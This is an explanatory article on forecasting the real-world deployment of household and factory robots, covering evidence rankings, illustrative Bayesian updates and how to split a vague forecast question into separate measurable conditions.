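Ando wants the last two entries to become separate tests. He proposes setting up and piloting the robot at one site, then moving it to another, updating its software and testing it under bad conditions such as a lost network connection or low battery. He also argues that some results shouldn't compensate for others. A robot with a 99% success rate and no evidence of safe updates would fail his test for deployment, whereas averaging the two scores would hide the problem.

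The card has no track record as a forecasting tool yet. Ando acknowledges that nobody has validated the framework at scale and that it sets no universal thresholds. He suggests checking whether a robot's card at the start of a pilot predicts later interventions, breakdowns and withdrawals. Until then, forecasters can use the card mainly to avoid assuming that an unmeasured quantity is good.

### Ranking the evidence

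Song and colleagues rank VLA benchmarks in five levels by how much a result reveals about real-world deployment, from ordinary simulations up to fully reported tests on real robots. Ordinary simulations rank lowest because they predict real performance well only if their developers have matched them to a particular robot and set of tasks. Song and colleagues also find that some popular simulations no longer distinguish the best models. For example, several models exceed 98% on LIBERO, while strong models score around 40% to 55% on RoboCasa, a harder kitchen simulation.

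Their scale covers research tests but not customer use. The next table extends from videos to paid service. All the percentages are invented, and each row updates the 20% forecast separately. The third column gives the chance of seeing the evidence by the end of 2028, first if the household milestone arrives by 2035 and then if it doesn't.

| Evidence | What it should move | Chance with / without milestone | New forecast |
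|---|---|---|---|
| Edited video of one chore | Range, slightly | 99% / 97% | 20% |
| Broad demonstration from plain instructions | Range | 90% / 60% | 27% |
| Company's own laboratory tests, 95% success over hundreds of attempts | Success on familiar chores | 80% / 40% | 33% |
| Company-run trial with 95% success in unseen homes | Range and success in homes | 60% / 15% | 50% |
| Independent trial, weeks unattended in unseen homes | Success, speed and unattended hours | 50% / 5% | 71% |
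| Paid service doing a few chores unsupervised in hundreds of homes, with customers renewing | All of these, plus cost and safety | 40% / 1% | 91% |

A forecaster shouldn't multiply the ratios down the table, because a company that passes an independent trial will almost always have released videos too. Most of her update should come from her last and strongest piece of evidence.

Long factory runs are difficult to place in the table because their weight depends on the forecast. BMW says that Figure's earlier robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours during a ten-month pilot in South Carolina, according to Market Business News. That is about 72 parts an hour, over a far longer period than any laboratory test. For a forecast about factory work, the pilot belongs near the bottom of the table, with paid service. For a household forecast, it is much weaker evidence, since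 the robot did one job behind safety barriers and the totals don't include how often people stepped in.

Companies also announce long runs with few details that others can check. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI demonstrates Helix-02 humanoid robots on 8-hour shifts* reports Figure's claim, made in a post on X, that its robots work full shifts at human performance levels without human intervention. If the claim is accurate, one such shift is only enough evidence for an average of at least about two hours and forty minutes between interventions. A log of every shift in a month, including the bad ones, would be far more informative.

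A paid service is strong evidence only if the robot does the work. 1X's NEO doesn't yet meet this condition. The review *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites an MIT Technology Review assessment that NEO still needs a remote operator for most tasks. Sales of such a robot show that people will pay for help at home, but they should raise a forecast of unattended operation only as remote assistance falls.

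Renewals are stronger evidence than first orders because a customer who renews has seen the robot's failures. State of AI's *why we were wrong about humanoids*, a review of its forecasters' own failed prediction, lists renewals first among the evidence they now watch, along with utilization, intervention rates, maintenance, safety and the cost of fitting robots into existing work. The forecasters had judged the product correctly but misjudged how much investors would put into humanoid robots, which was roughly $3 billion in 2025. Investment and large orders are therefore weak evidence of reliability.

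### Writing better forecast questions

State of AI now says a robotics forecast has to specify whether it concerns technical capability, repeated deployment, cost or investors' enthusiasm, because the answers can differ for years. Within capability, Epoch AI already assesses success, speed and transfer separately. Forecasting sites could do the same, so that a change in one forecast would show what forecasters had learned.

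Take the vague question "Will robots be able to do household chores by 2030?" A single video could settle it for an optimist, and a skeptic could reject any robot that ever needed help. Here is a version that separates the parts. All four questions share one set of rules:

*By December 31, 2030, independent observers publish a trial of one robot model in at least 100 homes absent from its training data. The robot spends five days in each home and attempts five chores a day from a list of ten fixed beforehand. The software doesn't change, and the report includes every attempt and every human action, on site or remote.*

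- **Range:** Does the robot complete each of the ten chores at least once in at least 80 homes?
- **Success:** Does it also complete at least 95% of all attempted chores without help, at 95% confidence, after allowing for repeated attempts in the same home?
- **Speed:** Does it also take, on average, no more than five times as long as a person doing the same chores?
- **Unattended hours:** Does it also get through at least 90% of eight-hour days with nobody watching and no intervention?

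The trial would involve 2,500 attempts, equivalent to about 430 independent ones if *ρ* is 0.2. At that effective sample size, a robot could fail up to about 3% of its attempts and still satisfy the success question. Twenty robots could finish the trial in 25 working days.

The question on unattended hours is stricter than it looks. A robot that succeeds at 95% of chores will complete five chores without a failure on only 77% of days. To do so on nine days out of ten, it needs a success rate of about 98%, unless its owner accepts some unfinished chores. The question would have to specify whether an unfinished chore counts as an intervention. Under the definition used for deployment reliability, it does if a person has to finish it.

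Each question adds a condition to the one before, so the forecasts can't rise from one question to the next. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% for range, 28% for success, 21% for speed and 7% for unattended hours. Dividing each forecast by the one before it shows that she gives a robot with enough range a 40% chance of being reliable enough, a reliable one a 75% chance of being fast enough, and a fast one a one-in-three chance of working alone.

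If a broad demonstration then raises her forecast for range to 90% and changes nothing else, the others should become 36%, 27% and 9%. If she raises the last forecast to 30% instead of 9%, she must also have become more optimistic about success, speed or working alone, and readers can tell which from her other forecasts. Manifold's household question combines all of these in one price, so readers have to guess its traders' reasons from their comments.

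Under rules this strict, every question would resolve "no" if nobody paid for the trial, even if excellent robots were on sale. An author could ask separately whether a qualifying trial will take place and cancel the four questions if it doesn't, but the forecasts would then be too optimistic about robots in general, because companies would mostly submit robots they expected to pass. If no trial takes place, it may be better to have a named panel of roboticists settle the questions from sales records, service logs and customer surveys. This would introduce some judgment, but the answers would depend on the robots' work instead of a company's willingness to test them.
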